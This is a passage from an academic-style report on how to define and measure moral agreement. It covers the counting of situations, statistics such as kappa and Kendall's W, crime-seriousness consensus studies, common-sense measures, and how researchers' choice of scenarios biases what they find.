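*The Generality Problem Naturalized* (Olsson, 2011) describes two mistakes in classifying the process that produced a belief. If the type is so narrow that it has a single instance, the process is either perfectly reliable or completely unreliable, depending on whether that one belief is true. If the type is too broad, obviously good and obviously bad beliefs are rated the same. Descriptions of moral situations can also be too narrow or too broad. If a description fits only one person on one evening, there is nobody else's behaviour to compare with hers, so measured disagreement is zero. If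 the description is "dealing with other people's property", returning a wallet counts as the same situation as squatting in an empty house.

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution, and with small changes they make a good test of rules for counting moral situations. The rule must be principled, which excludes choosing a type case by case to get the desired result. It must produce sensible groupings, and it must not rely on the evaluation it is supposed to explain. A reliabilist can't define the relevant type as "belief based on adequate evidence", because the theory would then be reliabilist in name only. Similarly, if we want to measure how far people agree about what is wrong, we can't use their judgments about which acts are wrong to decide where one moral situation ends and another begins.

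### Four rules for counting

Gert has a rule of his own, although he designed it to test whether people are being impartial. He lists ten questions about a violation of a moral rule, and two violations are of the same kind if all ten have the same answers. They ask:

- which rule the act violates
- which harms it causes, avoids or prevents
- what the person harmed believes and wants
- whether one party has special duties toward the other
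- what goods the act brings about
- whether it prevents a violation
- whether it punishes one
- whether there are morally better alternatives
- whether the agent acts intentionally or only knowingly
- whether there is an emergency

This excludes many details, such as the colour of the wallet and the finder's name. A friend's violation is of the same kind as a stranger's unless their duties or some other feature on the list differ. But Gert doesn't say how finely to distinguish the answers, so losing £20 and losing £21 may or may not be the same harm. If each question had only two possible answers, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of violation, and with three answers there would be 59,049. If we record the victim's beliefs and desires in full, almost every violation is the only one of its kind.

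The rule also has trouble with Conee and Feldman's third condition. The question about morally better alternatives asks for a moral judgment. Answers about which rule was violated can depend on moral views too. Someone who thinks morality protects a foetus will say that an abortion violates the rule against killing, while someone who thinks it doesn't may say that no rule is violated. They would then be describing different kinds of act, and a researcher who applied the ten questions strictly might conclude that they weren't disagreeing about the same situation. Gert would want such disputes counted, but that would require recording the facts of the case separately from the parties' moral descriptions of it. The ten questions also don't cover situations in which no rule is at stake, such as deciding whether to give to a beggar.

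A second rule is to count tokens, which here are individual decisions made at particular times. This solves part of the problem with the wallet. If people find 900 wallets and make 100 decisions about abortion, there are 1,000 decisions whether we treat the wallets as one type or many. But we still need types to measure disagreement, because only one person makes each decision. It can also be unclear when a decision takes place. A man who became a vegetarian years ago may never have thought about it since, while every time his sister orders lunch, she wonders whether to eat meat. If we count only conscious decisions, he made one and she has made thousands, and we leave out most of the quiet agreement that Gert points to. If decisions can be unconscious, we also need the earlier rule about omissions.

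Psychologists have also developed general taxonomies of situations. One of them, DIAMONDS, rates a situation on eight dimensions, which are duty, intellect, adversity, mating, positivity, negativity, deception and sociality. It is useful here because nobody designed it to support a view about moral agreement. Splitting each dimension into high and low would give 2⁸ = 256 cells, and a researcher could check that a set of moral situations was not drawn from just a few of them. But the taxonomy is too coarse to tell moral situations apart. Finding a stranger's wallet and noticing an error in a colleague's expenses might get the same eight ratings, even though people might agree about the one and not the other. The ratings are also on continuous scales, so someone still has to decide how much they must differ for two situations to count as distinct.

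The last rule is to let people decide which situations are alike. Most people shown a spaniel will say "dog", although "animal" and "spaniel" would be just as accurate. Psychologists call this middle level of description the basic level. Olsson argued that the generality problem is partly an empirical question about how far people converge, and that research in cognitive psychology gives some reason for optimism. *A Reliabilism Built on Cognitive Convergence* (2013) reports two experiments in which people named belief-forming processes in their own words, and the results support a basic level there too. Researchers could study moral situations the same way, by giving people detailed accounts of what happened and asking them to say briefly what kind of situation it was.

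Many people would probably call a situation "finding a wallet", and few would mention the owner's profession. I expect the names to differ more where people disagree morally, since one person might say "ending a pregnancy" and another "killing a baby" for the same act. Words like "murder" and "theft" are also a problem because they already include part of the moral verdict. A rule based on naming might therefore work well for the situations people agree about and badly for the rest.

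### Comparing people without a perfect list

No rule gives a single correct list of moral situations. A similar problem may be fatal to reliabilism, as Conee and Feldman think, because the theory has to say whether each belief is justified. They call the prospects of a solution "worse than bleak". But Olsson points out in a footnote that a reliabilist doesn't strictly need a unique type for each process. A class of types that are all reliable or all unreliable would be enough, since they would give the same verdict. Similarly, we don't need one correct list of moral situations if all the reasonable lists give the same answer to our question.

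When we split a situation into types, it helps to split its weight among them. If finding a wallet has half of the total weight and we split it into a thousand types, these should share that half instead of each getting as much weight as abortion. D then stays at about 0.28 in the first example, however many types we distinguish. It changes only if people's answers differ between types, in which case we have learned something from the finer description. Counting dated decisions divides the weight this way automatically, but we then have to estimate how often each kind of decision occurs.

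Comparisons between populations are safer than single figures, because if two towns answer identically worded questions, any oddities in the list affect both. If pairwise disagreement is lower in the first town for every situation on the list, D is lower there for any choice of weights, because each term in the sum is smaller or, where the weight is zero, the same. If the first town agrees more about wallets and white lies but less about abortion, the result depends on the weights, and a researcher who reports that one town agrees more than the other has to defend the choice of weights.

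Comparing towns can't check Gert's "nearly all", because his claim isn't about differences between towns. The claim could still hold up if D were low on several lists, some describing situations broadly and others in detail, that people with different views had drawn up before seeing any answers. If D were low only on the broad lists, as in Ann Arbor and Tallahassee, we should conclude that people agree on principles and disagree on the applications tested. Averaging the results from the broad and detailed lists into a single figure would then be misleading.

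## How agreement is measured

The same answers to the same situations can show near-total agreement on one statistic and weak agreement on another. The simplest statistic is percentage agreement, the share of situations on which two people give the same answer. If we average it over all pairs of people and subtract the result from 100%, we get D for a list whose situations are weighted equally.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

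Suppose Ruth and Sam judge 100 situations as "fine" or "wrong". They agree that 95 are "fine" and 1 is "wrong", and they disagree on the other 4, with each calling two of them "wrong". Their percentage agreement is 96%.

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, measures chance-corrected agreement: how far two people agree beyond what they would reach if each answered at random at their usual rates. Ruth and Sam each say "fine" 97 times and "wrong" 3 times. At those rates, random answers would both be "fine" with probability 0.97 × 0.97 and both "wrong" with probability 0.03 × 0.03, so chance agreement is about 0.942. Kappa takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

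κ = (0.96 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942) ≈ 0.31

If they had agreed that 48 situations were "fine" and 48 were "wrong", and disagreed on the same 4, percentage agreement would still be 96%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.92.

Sam condemns 1 of the 3 situations that Ruth condemns, or 33%, and 2 of the 97 that she accepts, or about 2%. Because Ruth and Sam condemn equally often, kappa is the difference between these two rates, 0.31. In the balanced case the rates are 96% and 4%, so kappa is 0.92. Kappa therefore measures how much knowing Ruth's verdict helps us predict Sam's, which is very little if both accept nearly everything.

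Medical researchers have argued about this for decades. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* gives a clinician's typical question as "Is my diagnosis in agreement with that of my colleagues?" A low kappa can suggest that the answer is "no" even when the colleagues nearly always agree. Xie (2013) lists this as one of two well-known paradoxes. The other is that kappa can rise when two raters use the categories at different rates. If Ruth had said "wrong" in all 4 cases where she and Sam disagreed, she would have called five situations wrong and Sam only one, and kappa would have risen slightly, to 0.32.

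Gert's claim is about how often people's verdicts coincide, so the relevant figure is 96%, provided the 100 situations represent ordinary life. Kappa discounts most of that agreement as what chance could have produced. But Ruth and Sam both think it's fine to buy bread or sit down on a bus, and this is part of what they agree about. Kappa is more useful to someone who is angry about something and wants to know whether her neighbours will be angry too. In the first example, the chance that Sam shares Ruth's disapproval is only one in three. *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) notes that a researcher may want separate figures for agreement on positive and on negative answers, which would meet both needs. For Ruth and Sam, the figures would be 98% for "fine" and 33% for "wrong".

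Both statistics depend on which situations are on the list, but in different ways. The table adds two kinds of situation to the original 100.

| List | Both "fine" | Both "wrong" | Split | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 1 | 4 | 96% | 0.31 |
| With 900 trivial situations | 995 | 1 | 4 | 99.6% | 0.33 |
| With 10 atrocities | 95 | 11 | 4 | 96.4% | 0.83 |

Including the 900 trivial situations, such as a commuter not strangling the man in the next seat, reduces measured disagreement by nine-tenths but hardly changes kappa. Using kappa therefore gives some protection against padding the list with such cases. But adding a few atrocities that everybody condemns would raise kappa sharply, making two people who otherwise rarely disapprove of the same things appear to agree closely.

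### Rankings and the parts of a rating

Many studies ask how wrong something is instead of whether it is wrong. Here three people rate three acts from 1 (least serious) to 9 (most serious):

| | White lie | Keeping excess change | Robbing a neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruth** | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| **Sam** | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| **Tess** | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Kendall's W measures how much people agree on the order of things. We replace each person's ratings with ranks and add up the ranks each act receives. The more people agree on the order, the further apart these totals are. W is the sum of the squared distances of the totals from their average, divided by the largest value that sum could have. With m people and n acts, the largest value is m²(n³ − n)/12. Ruth, Sam and Tess all rank the three acts in the same order, so the totals are 3, 6 and 9. The sum and its largest possible value are both 18, so W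 is 1.

People can have a W of 1 and still reach different verdicts. If a rating of 5 or more means "this should not be done", Ruth allows people to keep excess change and the other two forbid it. Similarly, a study discussed later reports a W of 0.95 for ranked crimes, which shows that people put those crimes in nearly the same order, but not that they agree on which ones should be forbidden.

Splitting the variance of the ratings keeps the information that ranks discard. The nine ratings average 5, and their squared distances from that average add up to 64. If everybody had given each act its average rating (2, 5 and 8), the total would have been 54. So 84% of the variation is shared, meaning it comes from differences between acts that the three people see in common. Another 6 comes from differences in how strict the three people are (Ruth's ratings average 4, Sam's 5 and Tess's 6). The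 last 4 comes from personal opinions about particular acts. For example, Sam thinks keeping the change is much worse than a white lie, while Ruth sees little difference.

That last part also contains slips and passing moods. A researcher has to ask the same people the same questions twice to separate these from lasting opinions. Clinicians also want to know whether they would make the same diagnosis twice.

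For yes/no answers, the shared part of the variance is a version of kappa. *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* credits Fleiss (1971) and several others with extending kappa to many raters. In a large group, Fleiss's version equals 1 − D/E, where E is the chance that two answers differ when drawn from the pooled answers to all the questions. In the earlier example of affairs and abortion, D was 0.34 with equal weights. Across both questions, 68.5% of answers were "morally wrong", which makes E about 0.43 and kappa about 0.21. Two-thirds of pairs agree on an average question, but only a fifth of the variation is shared because the percentages of people who condemn affairs and abortion are not very far apart.

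The shared part therefore depends on how much the listed acts differ. In the table above, removing the robbery lowers it from 84% to 63%, although the other ratings stay the same.

### Four kinds of consensus about crime

The same problem affected a large body of research on how serious people think various crimes are. Researchers usually averaged the ratings within each social group, correlated the averages and reported a consensus if the correlation was high. Miethe (1984), in *Types of Consensus in Public Evaluations of Crime*, argued that they had not specified which kind of consensus they meant, and drew two distinctions. Relative consensus is agreement on the order of the crimes, while absolute consensus requires the ratings themselves to be similar. Global consensus covers the whole list, while local consensus covers only one part of it, such as violent crimes. The two distinctions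 give four kinds of consensus, and most earlier studies had found only global relative consensus.

Miethe used existing data on 140 offences to compare agreement overall with agreement within each type of offence. A quota sample of 125 white and 75 black Baltimore residents had each rated some of the offences from 1 to 9. The two groups' average ratings correlated at .897 across all 140 offences. Within types, the correlations were above .93 for violent, white-collar and victimless crimes, .837 for public order offences, and only .667 for property offences.

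Miethe tested for absolute consensus by fitting the line that best predicted white respondents' average ratings from black respondents' averages, then checking whether it differed significantly from the line on which the two are equal. It did when all 140 offences were analysed together. An act that black respondents rated 6 on average got about 5.6 from white respondents. The line also differed significantly for property crimes and for victimless crimes analysed separately. The test found no significant difference for violent, white-collar or public order offences, but there were only 13 white-collar offences, and a test on so few can easily miss a real difference.

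People may also give different ratings because they use the scale differently. According to *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* (2026), ordinary rating scales can make a minor wrong look as immoral as a war crime involving murder. This result disappears when people judge each act against an explicit benchmark. Someone who gives a prank a 9 may be comparing it only with other pranks. If people make different comparisons, absolute consensus would be lower even among those with the same moral opinions.

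#### Averages hide individual disagreement

Much of the .897 comes from averaging. Miethe also correlated each person's ratings with the average for everyone, and the mean correlation was .567. Between pairs of individuals, the mean was .311, so one person's ratings account for about a tenth of the variation in another's.

The three figures are consistent with each other. When we average many people's ratings, their personal differences mostly cancel out and what they share remains. If two individuals typically correlate at r, then the averages of two groups of n people from the same population correlate at about

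nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = .311 and n = 37, roughly the smallest number of black respondents who rated any act, this is .94. So we should expect a correlation above .9 between two groups even if individuals agree rather weakly. Such a correlation is good evidence that the groups do not differ much, but D is about pairs of individuals, for whom the relevant figure is .311.

Miethe also measured how far respondents' race, sex, age, education and experience of crime explained the differences in their ratings of each offence. On average, these explained about 9% of the differences for violent offences, 14% for property offences and 19% for victimless ones. But he used eight predictors, counting combinations such as race with sex, and most offences had only about a hundred raters, so chance alone would produce about 8%. Background made some difference for property and victimless crimes and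 perhaps none for violent ones. Most of the disagreement was between people who were alike on these measures.

#### How extreme items raise a correlation

Miethe's most striking example is a study by Figlio (1975), in which adult and juvenile offenders held in institutions rated offences. The two groups' average ratings correlated at .962, but the correlation fell to .59 when Miethe recalculated it without the assaults.

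A correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise above and fall below their averages together, and an item far from the average counts for much more than one close to it. Suppose one group rates four minor offences 4, 5, 4 and 5, and another rates the same four 4, 4, 5 and 5. The correlation is 0. If we add a murder that both groups rate 9, the correlation across all five items is .94, although it is still 0 among the four minor offences. The murder alone accounts for four-fifths of that .94.

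However, correlations tend to fall when the items are more alike, because small differences are harder to rank consistently than large ones, so the lower figure is not the true level of agreement. In Figlio's data, both groups recognised the same large differences in seriousness (.962) but agreed less about the remaining offences (.59). Miethe's conclusion that individuals agree most on the most and least serious types of crime needs some caution for the same reason, since some of his categories are more varied than others. The victimless crimes included both homosexuality and selling heroin, and when he left out the sale of heroin and LSD, the average correlation between individuals and the group fell from .574 to .525.

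Miethe thought relative consensus was probably enough for deciding how to divide police resources between crimes, but that legislators who want penalties to match public opinion need absolute consensus. Gert's claim is about verdicts, so it also requires something close to absolute consensus, specifically on the things people are actually tempted to do. Few people in Baltimore were tempted to commit murder, but more were probably tempted to shoplift, and the groups agreed least about property offences, which included shoplifting. Still, people who disagree about how serious shoplifting is may all agree that one shouldn't do it, so seriousness ratings can differ without affecting what anybody does.

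### Common sense as a body of shared beliefs

The statistics so far compare people's answers to a list of questions. In *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024), Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts instead asked whether many people share a body of beliefs. The abstract (CSSLab, University of Pennsylvania, *Publications*) defines *pq* common sense as a fraction q of claims that a fraction p of people share. If everyone agreed on almost everything, p and q could both be close to 1.

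Whiting and Watts (2024) collected 4,407 claims that somebody had treated as obvious or at least plausible. Some were written on request, and the rest came from news articles, political campaign emails, aphorisms and two collections made for AI research, according to Liu's (2024) slides on the paper. Each of 2,046 people recruited online then rated 50 randomly chosen claims, which gave about 23 ratings per claim. Raters said whether they agreed with each claim and whether they thought most other people would.

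The two answers give each claim a score called commonsensicality, which is the square root of consensus times awareness. Consensus is 2|x − ½|, where x is the share of raters who agree with the claim, and it runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. Awareness is the share of raters who correctly predict the majority view. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2026) includes the example "Experience is imperative to run a country". Of 22 raters, 19 agreed and 21 thought others would, so consensus is 73%, awareness is 95% and the score is 83%. Pairwise disagreement, the measure used in this report, is 0.24 for this claim.

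To find p and q, Whiting and Watts needed everyone's answers to every claim, about nine million answers, but had only 102,300. According to CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*, they trained a statistical model to predict the missing answers, then searched for groups of people who matched on every claim in some set. Two people seem to have matched on a claim only if they answered both questions the same way, which is stricter than agreeing on the claim itself. Liu gives the results for 50 claims chosen across the whole range of scores. The largest group that shared a quarter of the claims contained about 8% of people, and almost nobody shared half. He adds that Whiting and Watts thought even these figures were probably too high, partly because the model tended to overestimate agreement.

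These numbers don't rule out widespread agreement. *pq* common sense can be low even when D is low, because people who usually hold the majority view can dissent on different claims. Suppose 90% of people hold the majority view on each of 50 claims, and dissent on one claim is independent of dissent on another. Two people then differ on 18% of claims on average, but only about 7% of people (0.9²⁵) hold the majority view on all of any given 25 claims, and about 0.5% hold it on all 50.

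Larger groups predictably share fewer beliefs, a finding that Knowledge at Wharton calls interesting. A new member can remove beliefs from the set that the whole group shares, but can't add any.

The right measure depends on which of Gert's statements we test. If people agree in the overwhelming number of situations, D should be low. If all thoughtful people use the same moral system, a large share of them should also give the same verdicts across a large set of situations, which is closer to *pq* common sense. This second kind of agreement is much harder to achieve across a whole population.

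The study wasn't about morality, and its claims ranged from geography to advice about whom to travel with. People agreed more about plainly worded facts about the physical world. Nguyen and colleagues found that factual claims scored an average of 9.38 points higher than opinions. Moral claims might therefore score below average, although "returning a wallet is right" could easily score higher than an aphorism about success. Nguyen and colleagues extended the method to 35 language models, but not to moral situations. Most of the models scored below the median human, though newer models have since replaced many of them. The researchers also split the human raters randomly into two halves, and the claims' scores in the two halves correlated at only .60. They take this as a sign of how much people vary, but each half had only about a dozen raters per claim, so some of the difference must be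 sampling error.

Measuring people's awareness of agreement separately from agreement itself is useful because Gert thinks people underestimate how much they agree. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* tested this awareness with concepts such as animals and politicians. Across most levels of actual agreement, people expected about two-thirds of others to give the same answer as they did, even when almost nobody agreed with them. If moral judgments follow the same pattern, people will overestimate agreement on contested cases, which is the opposite of the error Gert describes, though they might still underestimate agreement where it is nearly complete.

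### Cultural consensus theory

An anthropologist who asks villagers which plants cure a fever may not know the locally accepted answers. In the 1980s, Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder proposed cultural consensus theory as a way to infer both the answers and how well each person knows them. It assumes that the culture has one correct answer to each question. A person with competence k knows the answer with probability k and otherwise guesses. For yes/no questions, two people with competences k₁ and k₂ then match with probability

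½ + ½k₁k₂

The anthropologist estimates each person's competence from how often each pair of people gives the same answer. If the pairs among three people match on 86%, 81.5% and 78% of questions, the products of their competences are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, and the only competences that fit are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. She can then give more weight to the more competent people when she infers the culture's answers. Nguyen and colleagues note that their score for individuals resembles this idea of cultural competence.

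When researchers apply the theory to morality, they score a dissenter as someone who doesn't know the answer. A lone vegetarian in a village of meat-eaters would get a lower competence score, even though she knows what her neighbours think. Researchers also check whether people share one set of answers at all, using a factor analysis to look for separate patterns in whose answers match. By convention, they accept that there is a single culture if the largest factor is at least three times the size of the next.

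The result of this check depends on which questions are asked. Imagine two camps of equal size whose members always follow their camp's position. The camps agree on some questions and give opposite answers to the rest. For large camps, the ratio of the largest factor to the next is then the number of shared questions divided by the number of disputed ones. If a researcher asks 90 shared questions, on topics like returning wallets and keeping promises, and 10 disputed ones, on topics like abortion, the ratio is 9 and she finds one moral culture. If she asks 60 shared questions and 40 disputed ones, the ratio is 1.5 and the same people fail the check.

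## How situations are chosen for study

Results like this depend on what researchers ask, and they usually write the questions themselves or borrow them from earlier studies. Questions chosen this way may be a poor sample of moral situations, just as a pollster's friends and her colleagues' past respondents would be a poor sample of a country.

### Sampling situations as well as people

The psychologist Egon Brunswik criticized his colleagues for worrying about whether their participants represented people in general, but not about whether their experiments represented the situations people meet. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes his alternative, representative design. Its preferred form is representative sampling, in which a researcher defines an environment and draws situations from it at random, so that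 each kind appears about as often in the study as in the environment.

In a study published in 1944, an experimenter followed a student through her daily life for four weeks. At random moments, in 180 situations, the experimenter asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, and then measured it. In a passage that the Brunswik Society (2022) quotes, Brunswik argued that this kind of sampling takes account of occasional major failures "while at the same time fully recognizing the favorable cases". He was writing about perception and behaviour in general, but a random draw of moral situations would have the same advantage, because it would include disputes and quiet agreements in the proportions in which they occur in people's lives.

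The number of situations matters as well as how they are drawn. Suppose pairwise disagreement varies across situations with a standard deviation of 0.15. If we draw 15 situations at random, our estimate of average disagreement, D, has a standard error of 0.15/√15, or about 0.04. With 180 situations it is about 0.01. Interviewing ten times as many people about the same 15 situations would not reduce this error, because it comes from the choice of situations. If somebody wrote the list instead of drawing it at random, as Pew's pollsters did with their 15 kinds of behaviour, we cannot calculate a standard error for moral situations in general.

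How researchers choose cases can change what they find about real decisions. Dhami and colleagues describe a 1975 study of how judges in San Diego set bail. When 18 judges each considered eight invented cases, three of the four facts that the researchers varied had a statistically significant effect on the amount. In 105 real hearings before five of the judges, only one of the four did. But of the nine studies Dhami and colleagues found that compared representative cases with artificial ones, three concluded that the type of case made no difference.

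### The case of overconfidence

The clearest evidence that selection matters comes from research on confidence. Psychologists have often asked people general-knowledge questions, such as whether Atlanta or Baltimore has more people, and how sure they are of their answers. When people say they are 100% sure, they are typically right about 80% of the time. Many researchers saw this overconfidence as a basic flaw in human reasoning.

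Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, suspected that the choice of questions could make people look overconfident. Someone asked whether Atlanta or Baltimore is larger might not know their populations, but might remember that Atlanta has one of the world's busiest airports and that cities with such airports tend to be larger. Among the 50 largest American cities, this clue gives the right answer about 60% of the time. A person who relies on it and says she is 60% sure is therefore well calibrated if the experimenter draws pairs of cities at random. But the clue fails for Atlanta and Baltimore, since Baltimore was larger. If an experimenter who likes surprising questions chooses many pairs like this one, the same person will look overconfident.

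Gigerenzer and colleagues tested this with questions about German cities. When they drew the cities at random, participants answered 71.7% of the questions correctly, and their average confidence was 70.8%. On a set of selected questions, they answered 52.9% correctly, and their average confidence was 66.7%. Juslin, Winman and Olsson later reviewed 130 data sets and, according to Dhami and colleagues, found that overconfidence was close to zero on average when researchers had sampled questions representatively, even after allowing for difficulty. Hoffrage (2011), in *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic*, reports an experiment that failed to support the 1991 theory's prediction that accuracy would differ between two randomly sampled sets of questions. The review's finding about selection doesn't depend on that prediction.

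Moral philosophers have a similar reason for choosing unusual cases. To decide between two moral theories, they need cases where the theories imply different answers, so a case where everyone agrees to return a wallet doesn't help. This is a sensible way to test theories, but estimating the amount of moral disagreement from the resulting collection would be a mistake, just as it was a mistake to estimate people's overconfidence from trick questions. We still can't infer from this parallel how much disagreement a random sample would contain, because overconfidence nearly disappeared, but moral disagreement might only shrink.

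### Disputes that reach a court

*The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), by the legal scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein, gives the best-known account of which disputes go to trial. Suppose a claimant demands £10,000 and a trial would cost each side £3,000. If both sides are sure the claimant would win, she can expect £7,000 from a trial after costs, and the defendant can expect to lose £13,000, so both would do better to settle for any amount in between. But if the claimant thinks her chance of winning is 90% and the defendant thinks it is 20%, she wants at least £6,000 and he will pay at most £5,000, so they go to trial. Disputes with uncertain outcomes are therefore overrepresented in court.

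Criminal cases go through a similar filter, because prosecutors drop some cases and many defendants plead guilty, and this affects how we should read studies of agreement between judges and juries. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal jury trials, and the judge's verdict matched the jury's in 78% of them. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, repeated the exercise with 318 trials in four places and found 75% agreement. Judges and juries both usually convict, so they would often agree by chance. Agreement corrected for chance is much lower, with a kappa of about 0.43 in the older data and 0.36 in the newer.

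Judges and juries disagree on a quarter of the criminal cases that go to trial, so the figure doesn't apply to criminal cases in general. The researchers narrowed the sample further because the data came from a project on juries that cannot reach a verdict. They left out minor offences and looked for courts with enough deadlocked juries to study.

Studying only cases that go to trial may understate how often judges and juries would agree across all cases. They agreed in 92 of the 97 trials (95%) where jurors rated the evidence for conviction as strong, compared with 102 of the 149 (68%) where jurors rated it as middling. Jurors filled in their questionnaires after the trial, so some may have called the evidence strong because they had convicted. If nine in ten cases ended without a trial, and judge and jury would have agreed on 95% of those, agreement over all cases would be 93%, but a study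 of trials alone would still find 75%.

The filter is loose. Juries convicted in about two-thirds of the trials, and judges considered the evidence strong in more than a third, so plenty of fairly clear cases reached a verdict. Selection also makes places hard to compare. Judge and jury agreed in 88% of trials in Los Angeles and 66% in the Bronx, but Eisenberg and colleagues warn that different kinds of cases may go to trial in the two places. Much of the disagreement is about whether the evidence proves guilt, which is not a moral question, although Kalven and Zeisel attribute some of the disagreement to jurors' feelings about the defendant or the law.

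### Strange scenarios

Researchers can also choose situations that hardly anybody meets. Brunswik complained that without sampling, one can't tell whether an experiment is typical or "a bearded lady at the fringes of reality". Moral psychologists have argued about this. According to moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and others developed, people are prepared from birth to moralise at least five kinds of concern, including harm, fairness and purity. Part of the evidence is that people respond differently to harmful acts and impure ones.

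In *Impure or Just Weird?* (2015), Kurt Gray and Jonathan Keeney argued that studies comparing impure and harmful acts used impure acts that were also stranger and less serious, a problem they called scenario sampling bias. One example from this literature is a man masturbating to a picture of his sister. If people respond to him differently than to a man who punches a stranger, the reason could be that his act is impure or that they have never heard of anyone doing it.

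In a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Haidt, Jesse Graham and Peter Ditto mostly criticised how Gray and his colleagues had tested the theory, and did not address the point about strange scenarios. Seven experiments had found few significant differences between liberals and conservatives, but the samples were small, with 79 to 111 people each, and the researchers had counted moderates as conservatives. Both choices make a real difference harder to detect, so a finding of "no significant difference" from these experiments is weak evidence that liberals and conservatives agree.

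In the same post, Haidt and his co-authors concede that judgments about harm are more common than judgments based on the other foundations, at least in Western cultures, and that their earlier writing had sometimes suggested otherwise. A questionnaire with equal numbers of items for each foundation therefore gives purity more weight than it has in most Western people's lives. This could make measured agreement too low if people disagree more about impure acts than harmful ones, or too high if they disagree less.

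Purity may still be distinctive. Rottman and Young (2019) found that people's judgments of harmful acts depend heavily on how much harm is done and how often, while judgments of acts like sacrilege depend much less on magnitude and frequency. But strangeness might explain this too, and to find out, researchers would have to compare the impure acts with equally strange harmful acts.

Selection can also favour agreement, for example when researchers build scenarios only from principles they already know to be nearly unanimous. This method is at issue in *A Core of Agreement* (Braman, Kahan and Hoffman, 2010).

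### Conflicts that people post online

Researchers can avoid invented scenarios by using conflicts that people describe themselves. On r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum, people recount a dispute they were in and ask whether they were at fault. One millionaire asked about keeping the money secret from a partner. These disputes are much closer to everyday life than a runaway trolley, but they aren't a random sample of it. People who return extra change without a second thought have no dispute to post about. The forum may still include easy cases, because some people may post when they already know they are in the right and want to be told so.

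Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, began with 102,998 posts from this forum. They kept the 9,998 with at least 50 verdicts, and removed rare topics and potentially distressing ones such as death, race and sex. They then drew 135 dilemmas from the rest, with 54,827 verdicts in total. They chose 105 of these from posts where the minority view had 30% to 50% of the verdicts, and only 30 from posts where it had less.

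Pairwise disagreement is 0.42 at a 70/30 split, so D over the 135 posts would be at least 0.33 even if commenters had been unanimous on the other 30. That minimum comes from the researchers' selection rule, so D here does not measure the level of everyday moral disagreement. Chen and colleagues don't claim that it does. They were studying how people respond to division, and needed closely divided posts so that the two sides' certainty could differ in either direction.

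We can correct for oversampling with weights if we know how it was done. Suppose D is 0.48 among closely divided posts, 0.20 among the others, and 0.42 in the whole sample. If only a fifth of eligible posts are closely divided, the weighted figure is 0.2 × 0.48 + 0.8 × 0.20, or about 0.26. But weights can't correct for how people chose which conflicts to post, because there is no record of the ones they didn't post.

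Chen and colleagues used the dilemmas in an experiment with 2,159 people. Each participant judged two dilemmas and said how confident they were. Some then saw what share of Reddit users agreed with them, while a control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged the dilemmas again. In the control group, 5.3% of judgments weakened, meaning that the person changed their verdict or became less confident, compared with 15.9% in the group that saw how Reddit users were split. Seeing the split also made some people more confident. Of the judgments where confidence could still rise, 25.9% strengthened, compared with 8.6% in the control group.

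The 15.9% figure also depends on the choice of dilemmas. Judgments weakened in 27.3% of cases where participants learned they were in the minority and in 7.9% where they learned they were in the majority. For these rates to average 15.9%, about 41% of the judgments must have been minority ones, as expected with so many close splits. If only 5% had been minority judgments, the same rates would average about 9%. Even that is probably too high, since people in a large majority have less reason to doubt themselves than people in a narrow one.

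### What people conclude about their opponents

People outside universities also generalise from selected samples. *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* (2000) argues that people's samples over-represent whatever is nearby, salient or the focus of their attention, and that people are bad at correcting for this. If this is right, it supports Gert's unstated premise that people judge how common disagreement is by how much of it they hear.

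Puryear and colleagues (2024) found in *People Believe Political Opponents Accept Blatant Moral Wrongs, Fueling Partisan Divides* that Democrats and Republicans in the United States both overestimated how many people on the other side approve of acts that almost everyone condemns, such as embezzlement and child pornography. They therefore underestimated agreement where it is nearly complete. In the study of concepts such as animals and politicians, people made the opposite mistake and expected too many others to share their answers. The two results are compatible because the study of concepts was about people in general, not political opponents.

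Selected samples may not have caused the error. People who dislike their opponents might think badly of them whatever they see in the news. Some overestimation would also occur without any bias, because when the true share is close to zero, nearly every wrong guess is too high. But Puryear and colleagues found that learning about a single opponent who condemned such wrongs made people more willing to work with the other side, which is easier to explain if people rarely come across their opponents' views on matters that nobody disputes.

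### What a representative sample would require

Before drawing a representative sample of moral situations, a researcher has to define whose lives to sample, over what period, and what counts as one situation. Brunswik admitted that his own study of the student never precisely defined the population of objects it sampled. Defining the population is harder for moral situations because the definition also has to include a rule for omissions.

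To get a representative sample of moral situations, a researcher has to pick moments at random, which could be done by sending signals to people's phones. Asking people whether they were facing a moral decision would not be enough, because a shop assistant who never thought of cheating her customer would say no. The researcher would have to ask what she was doing, what else she could have done and whether she would have gained by it. Most signals would not catch a moral situation. If one in fifty did, a hundred people answering ten signals a day for a week would give 7,000 answers and 140 situations. These would probably not include decisions about abortion or life support. To include such decisions, the researcher would have to look for them separately, in hospitals for example, and then give them less weight the rarer they are.

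Only one person was in each situation, so other people would have to judge it from a description, and descriptions leave things out. When Brunswik replaced real objects with photographs to make his work more manageable, a critic objected that a still picture removes the clues we get from movement. A written account of a quarrel leaves out the tone of voice and usually the other person's version. Even with a good description, we would learn only how people judge the situation. To learn what they would do, researchers would have to put many people in it, as they did when they gave restaurant customers too much change, and that is practical for only a few kinds of situation.

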